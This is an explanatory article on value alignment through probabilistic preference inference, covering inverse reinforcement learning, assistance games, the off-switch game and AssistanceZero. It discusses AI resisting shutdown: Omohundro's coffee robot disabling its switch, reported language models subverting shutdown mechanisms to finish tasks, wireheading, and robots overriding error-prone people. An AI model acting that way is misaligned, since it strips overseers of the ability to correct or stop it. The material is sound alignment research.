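# Inferring human preferences as the goal of AI value alignment: what probabilistic models can and cannot capture

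## What a probabilistic model of someone's preferences is

Value alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that a machine should hold a probability distribution over what people might want and revise it by watching what they do, rather than pursue a fixed goal written in by its designers. This requires a probabilistic model of preferences, which takes in a record of behaviour and assigns probabilities to the preferences that might lie behind it. Psychologists and economists built such models long before anyone proposed them for AI, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

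### Preference, utility and reward

A preference is a ranking of outcomes by what a person would choose, all things considered. Someone who would take the train over the bus after weighing price, time and comfort prefers the train, even if the bus has nicer seats. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for those the person ranks higher. If the person ranks only outcomes, only the order of the numbers matters, so 2 and 1 serve as well as 200 and 1. The sizes become meaningful once the person also ranks gambles. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern listed consistency conditions under which a person who ranks gambles acts as if maximising the average value of some utility function. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) restates their theorem, in which the conditions fix that function except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary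 in the same way as those of a temperature scale.

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation and action. Utility is assigned to an outcome as a whole, while reward is assigned at each step, and the total reward over a course of action serves as its utility. A reward function represents preferences, and using one doesn't require believing that people have these numbers in their heads. For some tasks the rule is easy to write. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of chess, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It is unclear what rule an engineer should write for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, so it may be better to infer one from people who do these tasks well.

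The idea of inferring preferences from choices goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who set out the theory of revealed preference in 1938. A shopper who could afford either of two baskets of goods and buys the first has revealed a preference for it. Samuelson required consistency, meaning that the same shopper should not buy the second basket on another day when the first is still affordable. An economist can check this from prices, budgets and purchases, without access to the shopper's mind. But a single inconsistent purchase violates the condition, and real shoppers are often inconsistent. A probabilistic model relaxes the theory by treating a choice as evidence of a preference rather than proof.

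### What the designers have to write down

To treat choices as evidence, a model's designers need three things. The first is a set of hypotheses about what the person wants, each a ranking or a reward function. The second is a prior, which is the probability they give each hypothesis before seeing any behaviour. The third is a human model, which is the assumed link between a person's preferences and behaviour, including errors. For each hypothesis, the human model gives the probability that someone with those preferences would take each available action.

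Bayes' rule then combines the ingredients. Write $H$ for a hypothesis and $D$ for the observed behaviour:

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

The left side is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the behaviour. On the right, $P(H)$ is the prior and $P(D \mid H)$ comes from the human model. The denominator $P(D)$ is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the hypotheses, and it only makes the posteriors sum to 1. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the inference in this form, with reward functions as the hypotheses. Designers have used several standard distributions for the prior. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) mentions uniform, Gaussian and Beta priors as ways to include domain knowledge, and uses the uniform one.

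The usual human model is the Boltzmann choice rule, after a formula in physics. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses option $a$, with value $U(a)$, with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, U(a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta\, U(b))}$$

where the sum runs over all the options $b$ on offer. Better options get chosen more often, and worse ones still get chosen sometimes. The number $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes it, moving $\beta$ from zero to infinity takes the person from completely random choice to choosing the best option every time. Machine learning researchers call the same formula the softmax and economists call it the multinomial logit.

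### A choice between A and B

Suppose a person chooses between two dishes, A and B, and an observer entertains two hypotheses. Under the A hypothesis, A is worth one unit more to the person than B. Under the B hypothesis, B is worth one unit more than A. The prior is even, 0.5 each, and $\beta$ is 1. The Boltzmann rule then gives a probability of $e/(e+1)$, about 0.73, that the person picks A if the A hypothesis is true, and 0.27 if the B hypothesis is true. The person picks A. By Bayes' rule the posterior for the A hypothesis is

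$$\frac{0.73 \times 0.5}{0.73 \times 0.5 + 0.27 \times 0.5} = 0.73$$

Repeated choices are easier to follow in odds. Each choice of A multiplies the odds on the A hypothesis by $0.73/0.27 \approx e \approx 2.72$, and each choice of B divides them by the same factor. Three choices of A in a row bring the odds to about 20 to 1, a posterior of 0.95, and one choice of B after that lowers the posterior to 0.88.

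The result depends heavily on the observer's prior and assumed value of $\beta$. An observer who started with a prior of 0.1 for the A hypothesis would give it a probability of 0.69 after the same three choices. With an even prior, three choices of A raise the probability to only 0.57 if $\beta$ is 0.1, while a single choice raises it to 0.99 if $\beta$ is 5.

The list of hypotheses matters as well. Neither hypothesis allows for a person who has no preference and chooses by tossing a coin. After a hundred tosses, the tallies of A and B will differ by four or more about three times in four, and a difference of four is enough to put the posterior for one of the hypotheses above 0.98. So the observer will usually end up nearly certain of a preference the person doesn't have.

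Now let the observer drop the assumption that the gap in value is one unit, and watch thousands of choices in which the person takes A 73 percent of the time. Rearranging the Boltzmann rule for two options gives

$$\ln \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta\,[U(A) - U(B)]$$

and the observed frequency puts the right-hand side at 1. A gap of 1 with $\beta = 1$ fits. So does a gap of 10 with $\beta = 0.1$, or a gap of 0.1 with $\beta = 10$. More choices of the same kind pin down the product ever more closely and leave its two factors as uncertain as before. Pitis gives the general version: multiply every reward by some positive number, divide $\beta$ by the same number, and every choice probability stays where it was. Which dish the person prefers does come through, though only because the rule admits no negative $\beta$.

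Someone with a strong preference who chooses carelessly is therefore indistinguishable from someone with a weak preference who chooses carefully. This doesn't matter for predicting what the person will have for lunch tomorrow. But how strongly the person prefers dish A matters when a machine has to decide how much effort to put into getting it, or how to weigh this person's wish against someone else's.

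### Where the exponential comes from

The Boltzmann rule may look arbitrary, and researchers have offered several derivations of it. The oldest starts from an axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. In the equivalent form that *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) gives, the odds of choosing $a$ over $b$ are the same whatever else is on offer. Pitis shows how little more it takes to reach the exponential. Suppose the odds depend only on the difference in value, through some function $\psi$. With three options, the odds of $a$ over $b$ times the odds of $b$ over $c$ must equal the odds of $a$ over $c$, so

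$$\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2) = \psi(d_1 + d_2)$$

and the only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, $\psi(d) = \exp(\beta d)$. The argument needs that third option. With only two, as Pitis points out, Luce's condition does not force the exponential form, so in the example of dishes A and B the formula is the modeller's choice.

The Boltzmann rule can also be derived from random utility models. In these models, each option has a fixed utility plus a random disturbance, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. If the disturbances are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve used to model extreme values), the choice probabilities follow the Boltzmann rule, with $\beta$ equal to one over the scale of the disturbances.

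*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the disturbances as perturbations in how the person perceives the utilities. Rawat and Rust, following the practice in econometrics, treat them as real considerations that the person sees and the observer does not. On their account, the person makes no mistakes and only looks random from outside. A low $\beta$ may therefore mean that the person is confused or that the observer is ill-informed. Both accounts lead to the same formula, so an observer cannot tell from choice frequencies which is right. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help the person, because a helper should correct mistakes but respect reasons it cannot see.

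*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the formula without assuming disturbances. It assumes instead that a person settles for good enough, with an expected reward that falls short of the best by a fixed amount. Many probability distributions over choices fit that description. The Boltzmann rule is the one with the greatest entropy, meaning it adds the least further assumption, and $\beta$ falls as the shortfall grows.

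Luce's axiom also has a well-known failure when options are duplicates. A commuter who is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus drives half the time. If a blue bus is added, identical except for the paint, the Boltzmann rule predicts that the commuter will drive only a third of the time, because it treats the two buses as separate options, each as valuable as driving. *LESS is More* (2020) addresses this problem for robots that predict human movement, where the options are whole paths through space and many are nearly the same.

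### Behaviour that unfolds over time

Unlike choosing a dish, most behaviour is a sequence of acts, each of which changes what is possible next, and a person may accept something unpleasant now for the sake of something later. The standard way to describe this is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by five items: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Their running example is a car merging onto a congested freeway. The states could be the positions and speeds of the cars, and the actions could be braking or accelerating by various amounts. The reward function would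 then reflect how the driver trades speed against safety.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in every state, or gives a probability to each action. Its value from a starting state $s_0$ is the discounted reward that it can be expected to bring:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, \pi(s_t))\right]$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and looks for the policy with the highest value. Inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL, runs the other way: it infers a reward function from observed behaviour. To carry the Boltzmann rule over to an MDP, researchers replace the value of an option by $Q^*_R(s,a)$, the total discounted reward that a person with reward function $R$ can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally ever after. A driver who brakes early loses a little speed at once, but $Q^*_R$ also takes in the safer gap ten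 seconds later. For a record $D$ of states and actions, *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) multiplies the probabilities of the single acts:

$$P(D \mid R) = \prod_{(s,a) \in D} \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*_R(s,a))}{\sum_{b \in A} \exp(\beta\, Q^*_R(s,b))}$$

Bayes' rule combines this with a prior over reward functions to give a posterior, as it did for the two dishes, but doing so takes far more computing. There are infinitely many candidate reward functions, so programs draw samples from the posterior instead of listing every case, and they have to solve the MDP again for each new sample.

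The formula also has an oddity that Rawat and Rust point out. It assumes the person chooses imperfectly at every step, yet it calculates the value of each act as if the person would choose perfectly from the next step on. Econometric models avoid this by including the randomness of future choices when calculating each act's value.

### From choice theory to inverse reinforcement learning

The economist Daniel McFadden turned random utility into a working statistical method for single choices in 1973, and John Rust extended it to sequences of decisions in 1987. Economists wanted such models so they could predict what people would do under conditions that had never occurred. Rawat and Rust describe a later study that used one to infer the preferences of Danish car owners under very high taxes on new cars and then compute the effects of lower taxes.

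Russell (1998) introduced inverse reinforcement learning to computer science in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. According to Arora and Doshi, Russell suggested using it to build computational models of human and animal behaviour, and argued that a reward function transfers to new circumstances better than a policy does. A small change in the surroundings can make a learned policy useless while the reward function still holds. Rawat and Rust write that the econometric and computer science literatures began independently, though Russell's bibliography includes a 1994 paper by Rust.

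Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They faced the problem that any given behaviour is optimal under many reward functions. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, because it makes all policies equally good. To choose among the reward functions, Ng and Russell used a heuristic, picking one under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by as much as possible.

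Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm would perform nearly as well as the expert it learned from, judged by the expert's own unknown reward function, even if it never recovered that function. This is enough for a machine that only has to copy a skill, but not for one that must serve the expert's wishes in situations the expert never demonstrated.

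Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir put the problem into Bayesian form in 2007, with a prior, a Boltzmann human model and a posterior over rewards. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's heuristic gives the same answer as choosing the most probable reward function under a prior that favours mostly zero rewards. The earlier method had therefore relied on an unstated prior.

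A year later, Ziebart et al., in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assigned probabilities to whole sequences of decisions instead of single acts, to model driving data that they described as noisy and imperfect. Rawat and Rust report that the method correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the Pittsburgh taxi drivers' routes held back for testing. A refined version from 2010 turned out to be mathematically equivalent to the econometric model with Gumbel disturbances. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is from 2024, when a team at Google fitted a route preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips in Google Maps. The routes it recommended were 16 to 24 percent better on the team's measure of quality.

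Russell wants to use these models for much more than predicting a driver's route, and researchers have taken four positions on whether they are adequate for that. Russell holds that a machine that is uncertain about human preferences, and learns them from behaviour in what he calls an assistance game, will be useful and accept correction. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann hold that behaviour alone can never determine preferences, because any behaviour fits many combinations of aims and errors. Others reply that people err in regular ways that psychology can describe, and that including these regularities in the human model makes the inference good enough to use. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that preferences are the wrong target for alignment, however well a machine infers them.

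## Russell's case for machines that learn what people want

Russell's argument starts from how AI researchers define success. In what he calls the standard model, people specify an objective, build a machine to achieve it, and judge the machine's intelligence by how well its actions serve that objective. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, points out that several neighbouring fields work the same way. Control theorists minimise cost functions, operations researchers maximise rewards, and economists maximise the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups. In all of these fields, the objective comes from outside the method, and practitioners assume it is correct.

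### Why fixed objectives fail outside the laboratory

The standard model suits chess because the rules define winning. Few other tasks come with a definition of success. When a machine recommends medical treatments, for example, the relevant preferences belong to patients, families, doctors, insurers and taxpayers, and nobody knows them all in advance. In an earlier essay, *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell imagines a domestic robot that cooks the cat for dinner because it doesn't realise that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. The robot's designers had left pets out of its objective, and a machine that maximises an objective gives no weight to anything the objective omits.

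A weak machine with a faulty objective does limited harm, and people can correct it, but a capable one may have a reason to stop them. Russell takes this point from Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher who argued in 2008 that intelligent machines will tend to preserve themselves whatever their goals. A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee doesn't need a survival instinct to have a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee once someone has switched it off. Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. If Omohundro is right, a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective would anticipate this and have a reason to prevent it.

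Russell thinks a highly competent machine is dangerous when the people instructing it cannot state their preferences completely and correctly, even if the machine is not conscious or malicious. He traces the problem to a definition of intelligence that researchers carried over from humans, who are called intelligent when they achieve their own objectives. That definition makes sense for people because they are entitled to have their own objectives. A machine's objectives are only somebody's attempt to write down what people want, and Russell argues that it is irrational to deploy a machine that pursues them rigidly when there is a significant chance that they are wrong.

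### The three principles

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell proposed to replace the standard model with three principles:

1. A machine has one objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine does not know what those preferences are.
3. Whatever it learns about them comes, in the end, from what people do.

The first principle rules out any purpose of the machine's own, including staying switched on. The second means that the machine assigns probabilities to many hypotheses about what people want. The third is broad, because Russell counts choices, inaction, commands, requests, permissions, artifacts and social structures as behaviour. A machine may therefore learn whether someone takes sugar by asking, or infer from a fence around a vegetable patch that somebody wants to keep rabbits out.

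Russell defines preferences as rankings of "lotteries over complete futures". A complete future is everything that happens from now on, and a lottery assigns probabilities to several such futures. This definition covers tastes, but also a person's concern for strangers or future generations, so long as that concern affects how the person ranks the futures.

The earlier essay's use of the word "values" for what humans want caused confusion. Nathan Gardels, editor-in-chief of *Noema*, wrote an essay asking which values AI should align with, given that cultures disagree about the good life. Russell's reply, which Gardels published in *Human-Compatible AI*, called this a straw man and said that nobody he knew in the field expected to put a single universal set of values into a machine. Russell wanted people to avoid "putting in values" at all, because getting them right is so difficult and getting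 them wrong could be catastrophic. He had used "value" as economists do, to mean the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise", and he now prefers the word "preferences".

Russell proposes instead that machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while treating the predictions as uncertain and incomplete. This could mean billions of separate models, and he notes that Facebook already maintained more than two billion individual profiles. Where people's preferences conflict, he accepts that somebody, whether an AI system or the United Nations, has to make trade-offs.

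The reply answers the charge that Russell would impose his own idea of a good life on everyone. But the designers still have some influence over what a machine learns from what people do, because they supply its set of hypotheses, its prior and its model of human behaviour.

### When uncertainty changes what a machine should do

In the 1980s, AI researchers accepted that machines would be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of their actions, but for decades most still assumed that the machine knew its objective exactly. Russell suggests that they neglected uncertainty about the objective because it makes no difference in standard decision problems.

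Suppose a robot gives probability $p_i$ to each candidate reward function $R_i$ and will never learn anything more about which is right. The expected value of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$\sum_i p_i V^{\pi}_{R_i} = V^{\pi}_{\bar R}, \qquad \text{where } \bar R = \sum_i p_i R_i$$

The two sides are equal because a policy's value is a sum of expected rewards, and the average of several sums is the sum of the averages. So the best policy for the uncertain robot is also the best policy for a robot certain that the reward function is $\bar R$.

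Take a household robot that could clear some old boxes out of the garage. It gives a probability of 0.6 to the hypothesis that the owner wants them gone, in which case clearing them is worth +10. It gives 0.4 to the hypothesis that they hold keepsakes, in which case clearing them is worth −8. Leaving them alone is worth 0. If the owner is out of reach and no other evidence will turn up, the robot should go by the average:

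$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-8) = 2.8$$

Since 2.8 is more than 0, the machine should clear the boxes, just as it would if it were certain that clearing them was worth 2.8.

If the owner is in the next room, the uncertain robot can ask whether to clear the boxes and act on the answer. A robot certain of the value 2.8 would gain nothing from asking, since no answer could change its decision. The two robots are no longer equivalent, because only the uncertain one has a reason to ask, wait for a reaction or start with something it can undo. Russell regards this flow of information about preferences, from people to the machine while it runs, as the main difference between his model and the standard one.

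### The assistance game

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, but Russell finds two flaws in using it directly to learn what people want. The first is that a robot that watches its owner make coffee and adopts the owner's reward function may end up wanting coffee itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising the owner's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second is that IRL has the robot only watch, while the person makes no effort to teach it. An owner who wants useful help would do better to explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is and let it practise, even if the first few cups are undrinkable.

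To allow for this, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell made the person and the robot players in one game, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Researchers now call it an assistance game. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, who also credit a 2014 paper by Fern and others with the idea, define it by the following items:

- a set of states $S$, and sets of actions $A^H$ for the human and $A^R$ for the robot
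- a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters, where each $\theta$ describes one thing the person might want
- a distribution $p(s_1, \theta)$ from which the starting state and the true $\theta$ come
- a transition distribution $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t)$
- a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ that both players share, and a discount factor $\gamma$

The human sees $\theta$ and the robot doesn't. A human policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ can therefore depend on the person's goal, while a robot policy $\pi_R(a^R \mid h)$ can depend only on the history $h$ of states and actions so far. Both players try to maximise the same quantity over $T$ steps:

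$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

In the garage example, $\theta$ would represent whether the boxes hold keepsakes. The owner does not have to be able to write down the reward function. Russell uses "know" in the sense that people know how "cat" and "cut" differ in sound without being able to state the acoustic rule.

Because the person and the robot share a reward, both benefit when the person teaches and the robot treats the person's actions as lessons rather than ordinary behaviour. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solved larger games than before and found that the simulated human behaved like a teacher. The robot achieved more for the human by interpreting this behaviour as teaching.

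The game also changes what it means to reward a machine. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a person could score the robot by pressing a button, and the robot would try to maximise its total score. A capable robot might then find a way to make the person press the button constantly, which researchers call wireheading. In Russell's formulation, the score is only evidence about the person's preferences, and the robot's actual reward depends on how well it satisfies them. Tampering with the person would spoil that evidence without satisfying those preferences any better. If the designers also specify that only the person's original preferences count, the robot gains nothing by changing what the person wants.

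Russell lists some results for such games. Under certain assumptions about the robot's prior, the person is never worse off in expectation with the robot than without it. A robot that doesn't know how people value some feature of the world will generally avoid disturbing it. Even a robot that knows nothing about a person's preferences will take actions that give the person more options. The most discussed result concerns the off switch.

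### The off switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell returned to Omohundro's problem in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The robot moves first. It can carry out a planned action without oversight, for instance by disabling the switch, or it can switch itself off or wait and let the person decide. Let $U$ be the action's value to the person, where switching off is worth 0. The robot has only a probability distribution over $U$.

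Suppose the person knows $U$ and decides rationally. They will let the robot proceed if $U$ is positive and switch it off if $U$ is negative, so waiting brings $\max(U, 0)$. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as $U$ and at least as large as 0. The same must hold on average:

$$E[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(E[U], 0)$$

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the expected value of the better alternative, going ahead or switching off. So leaving the decision to the person never lowers the robot's expected value.

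In the garage, going ahead yields 2.8 and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits, the owner allows the good act and stops the bad one, which yields

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

Waiting is worth 3.2 more than going ahead, because the owner's veto removes a 0.4 chance of losing 8. In general, this advantage equals $E[\max(-U, 0)]$, the expected harm that a veto would prevent.

The robot keeps the switch working, even without a rule requiring it to obey, because the owner has information it lacks and the owner's decision will reflect that information. If the robot were certain that $U$ was positive, as the coffee robot with its fixed objective is, it would gain nothing by waiting. If waiting also had a drawback, even a small delay, the certain robot would act immediately.

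In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show that an uncertain robot defers only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost of consulting the person. In the example, the robot should ask as long as an interruption costs the owner less than 3.2.

The robot's incentive to defer also shrinks as it learns. If further evidence raises the probability that the owner wants the boxes gone to 0.95, a veto is worth only $0.05 \times 8 = 0.4$. An owner would want this from a well-informed robot, since one that checks every trivial decision is of little use. But this relies on sound probabilities, and a robot with a badly chosen prior could become confident of something false and stop deferring.

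### People who make mistakes

The derivation assumed that the person never errs. Suppose instead that the owner gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whichever answer is right. If the act is worth 10, the owner allows it with probability $1-e$. If it is worth −8, the owner allows it by mistake with probability $e$. Waiting now yields

$$0.6 \times 10(1-e) + 0.4 \times (-8)e = 6 - 9.2e$$

Going ahead still yields 2.8, so waiting is better only while $e$ is below $3.2/9.2$, or about 0.35. This robot would defer to an owner who is wrong one time in four but override one who is wrong two times in five.

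The threshold falls as the robot grows more confident. Write $G$ for the expected gain $E[\max(U,0)]$ and $L$ for the expected harm $E[\max(-U,0)]$. Waiting beats going ahead when

$$e < \frac{L}{G + L}$$

If the probability that the owner wants the boxes gone is 0.95, $G$ is 9.5, $L$ is 0.4, and the threshold drops to about 0.04. If the robot is certain that the act is good, $L$ is 0, and any chance that the person will make a mistake makes waiting worse than acting. So the argument holds only if the robot's uncertainty is large enough relative to the person's mistakes, and a designer can't guarantee this by making the robot more knowledgeable.

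A constant error rate is a crude model of human behavior. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast the problem as a game in which Nature first draws the act's utility from a probability distribution, and the robot must move without seeing it. Benavoli and colleagues say this analysis assumes that the person is rational with some probability and otherwise picks the worst option, which they call unrealistic. The owner with error rate $e$ behaves the same way, and is just as likely to make a mistake with a priceless heirloom as with an empty box.

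A Boltzmann-rational owner makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With a rationality parameter $\beta$ of 0.1, the owner answers wrongly about 27 percent of the time if clearing the boxes is worth 10 and 31 percent of the time if it is worth −8. Waiting then yields about 3.4, still more than going ahead. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the error rates rise to about 38 and 40 percent, and waiting yields about 2.5, less than going ahead. The robot's decision therefore depends on the $\beta$ its designers choose, and they cannot distinguish $\beta$ from the size of the utilities using choice frequencies alone.

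Benavoli and colleagues add learning to the game. The person first sends the robot a record of past choices. The robot starts with a prior over the person's utility function, updates it on the record and proposes an alternative to the status quo. It can then carry out the proposed act, do nothing or defer to the person. The person's judgement of each option includes random noise, so the person errs more often when the options are close in value. The paper proves that a robot facing a rational person never does better by avoiding supervision. If the person is error-prone, deferring is never best for a robot that is certain of the utility function, but it is sometimes best for an uncertain one, depending on how the noise compares with the uncertainty.

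Benavoli and colleagues checked this in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices for the robot to learn from. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Robots that kept an approximate posterior sometimes deferred, and it made little difference which of three approximation methods they used. They conclude that designers should not estimate people's utilities with a model that gives only point predictions, as an ordinary neural network does. The simulations support this, but only under the theorem's own assumptions. The robot in the game already knows how noisy the person's choices are and what distribution the person's utility function comes from, and a robot in a real home would know neither.

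The owner and the robot may also disagree about facts. Suppose the robot believes that damp has ruined everything in the boxes and the owner believes the contents are dry. The owner's refusal then reflects that belief as well as the owner's wishes, so the robot learns less from it about what the act is actually worth. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that work by Garber and others on such cases undermines both the original guarantees and their own, and leave the problem for future research.

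### Preferences with gaps and absolute priorities

So far we have treated a person's preferences as a complete ranking, meaning that they can always say which of two outcomes is better or that the two are equally good. Benavoli and colleagues argue that a safe machine has to be designed without this assumption. Someone choosing between a well-paid job abroad and a modest one near their parents may care about both money and family without having a fixed way to trade one off against the other. If forced to choose, they may weigh the two differently today than they would next month.

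A robot that assumes a single utility function will treat the changing answers as mistakes, and the apparent error rate will be highest where the two considerations favor different options. The earlier result implies that a robot certain about the averaged utility function will then have a reason to override the person, even though the person has made no mistake. Benavoli and colleagues let people answer that two options are incomparable, and have the robot learn several utility functions instead of one. With these changes, a robot facing a rational person again has no reason to avoid supervision. They add that the usual way of training language models on human comparisons forces annotators to pick a winner, which hides the cases where they find the options incomparable.

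Their last proposal concerns commands to shut down. They cite experiments by Schlatter and others in which 2025 language models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. One remedy would be to make obedience valuable. Suppose complying with a shutdown command is worth 100 and each finished task is worth 10. A robot with three tasks left will comply, since they are worth only 30, but with eleven left it will disobey, since they are worth 110. Any finite bonus fails once the list of tasks is long enough. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 20, so the robot could no longer tell a good way of doing a task from a bad one.

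The difficulty comes from the Archimedean property of ordinary numbers, by which enough small quantities always add up to more than any large one. Benavoli and colleagues drop this property and use a lexicographic utility, which ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. The robot first compares options by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction, and compares how well they serve the task only if they tie. No number of tasks can then outweigh the command, and the robot can still do its work well when nobody wants to stop it.

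This solves the problem in theory, but it differs from Russell's approach. In the off-switch game, the robot defers because it is uncertain about what the person wants. Here, the designers build in the priority of shutdown, and the robot learns only the preferences about tasks. Benavoli and colleagues build in this priority for a practical reason, since a robot would have trouble learning such a layered utility function from examples, even from a perfectly rational person. They also caution against extending the method to vaguer rules. A robot that gave "do not kill" absolute priority might refuse ever to drive a car, since every journey carries some small risk of a fatal accident. They leave open how to implement the scheme in a working system.

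### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only on a very small scale. One early method required the planner to consider, all at once, what the person would do under every possible goal. With two actions and ten possible goals, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations to consider. Malik and colleagues removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the person knows the goal, and their method no longer had to assume that the person is perfectly rational. Even so, Laidlaw and colleagues describe the work before theirs as limited to small grid worlds with around ten or fewer possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

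Laidlaw and colleagues, a Berkeley group that includes Russell, built a much larger game in Minecraft, a video game where players build with blocks. A person wants to build a particular house, and the assistant doesn't know which. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks with ten block types, which allows more than $10^{400}$ possible goals and over 20,000 actions. Each correct placement or removal of a block scores +1, and each incorrect one scores −1. The houses come from an existing collection that volunteers built, and the researchers kept some of them out of training to use in tests.

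The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, but it failed. Apparently, most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. The best of many variants completed 7 percent of the house. That variant rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. The researchers warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because an assistant might gain by preventing the person from acting.

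AssistanceZero, the researchers' algorithm, separates working out what the person wants from deciding what to do about it. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. To search this way, a program must estimate how good each move is and predict what will happen next. In an assistance game, both depend on a goal the assistant can't see. A neural network therefore uses the history of play to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and the search uses these predictions to compare possible actions. A simulated person working alone completed 71 percent of the house in 200 actions. With the new assistant, completion rose to 80 percent and the person's actions fell to 158. The assistant built 27 percent of the house itself.

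The choice of human model mattered a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models using records of five people building houses. One model, trained with PPO in a way that approximates Boltzmann rationality, finished 99 percent of the house within ten minutes, compared with 80 percent for real people, and predicted their individual actions very badly. Models that only imitated the recorded people predicted actions much better but built too slowly, finishing about 41 percent in the same time. The best compromise combined imitation with planning and finished 75 percent. Assistants trained with the imitation-and-planning models worked best across the whole set of simulated people, while those trained with the two purely reward-maximising models, including the Boltzmann-like one, did worst.

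The researchers then compared their assistant, AssistanceZero, with one trained by the first stages of the process companies use for chatbots. In those stages, a model learns to predict human actions and then to imitate an expert helper. The simulated person needed 245 actions when working alone, 241 with the imitating assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero.

Sixteen people also built houses alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an experienced human player. They rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that the assistant removed the remaining misplaced blocks after they broke one or two.

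This is good evidence that a machine can act well under uncertainty about an enormous number of goals, which many researchers had considered out of reach. It is weaker evidence that machines can discover what people want in ordinary life. The participants were building a house that the researchers had chosen and displayed as a transparent blueprint, and the house's value was simply the number of correct blocks. The study also did not compare assistance games with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind most chatbots. Laidlaw and colleagues left that method out because it normally relies on comparisons between single responses, and it is hard to judge whether one step to the left was more helpful than one step up.

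They sketch how an assistance game might train a chatbot. One language model would play a person with a task the assistant can't see, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would score badly if it merely fooled the simulated person and well if it asked a useful question early on. The judge and the simulated person would replace the blueprint and the recorded players used in Minecraft, so the result would depend on how well those two models represent real people.

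### The difficulties Russell grants

Russell calls machines of this kind "provably beneficial", but the proofs cover simple cases and rest on assumptions he describes as "reasonable (if not strictly true)". He says researchers will have to rebuild search, planning, reinforcement learning and other parts of AI, because they all assume a known objective.

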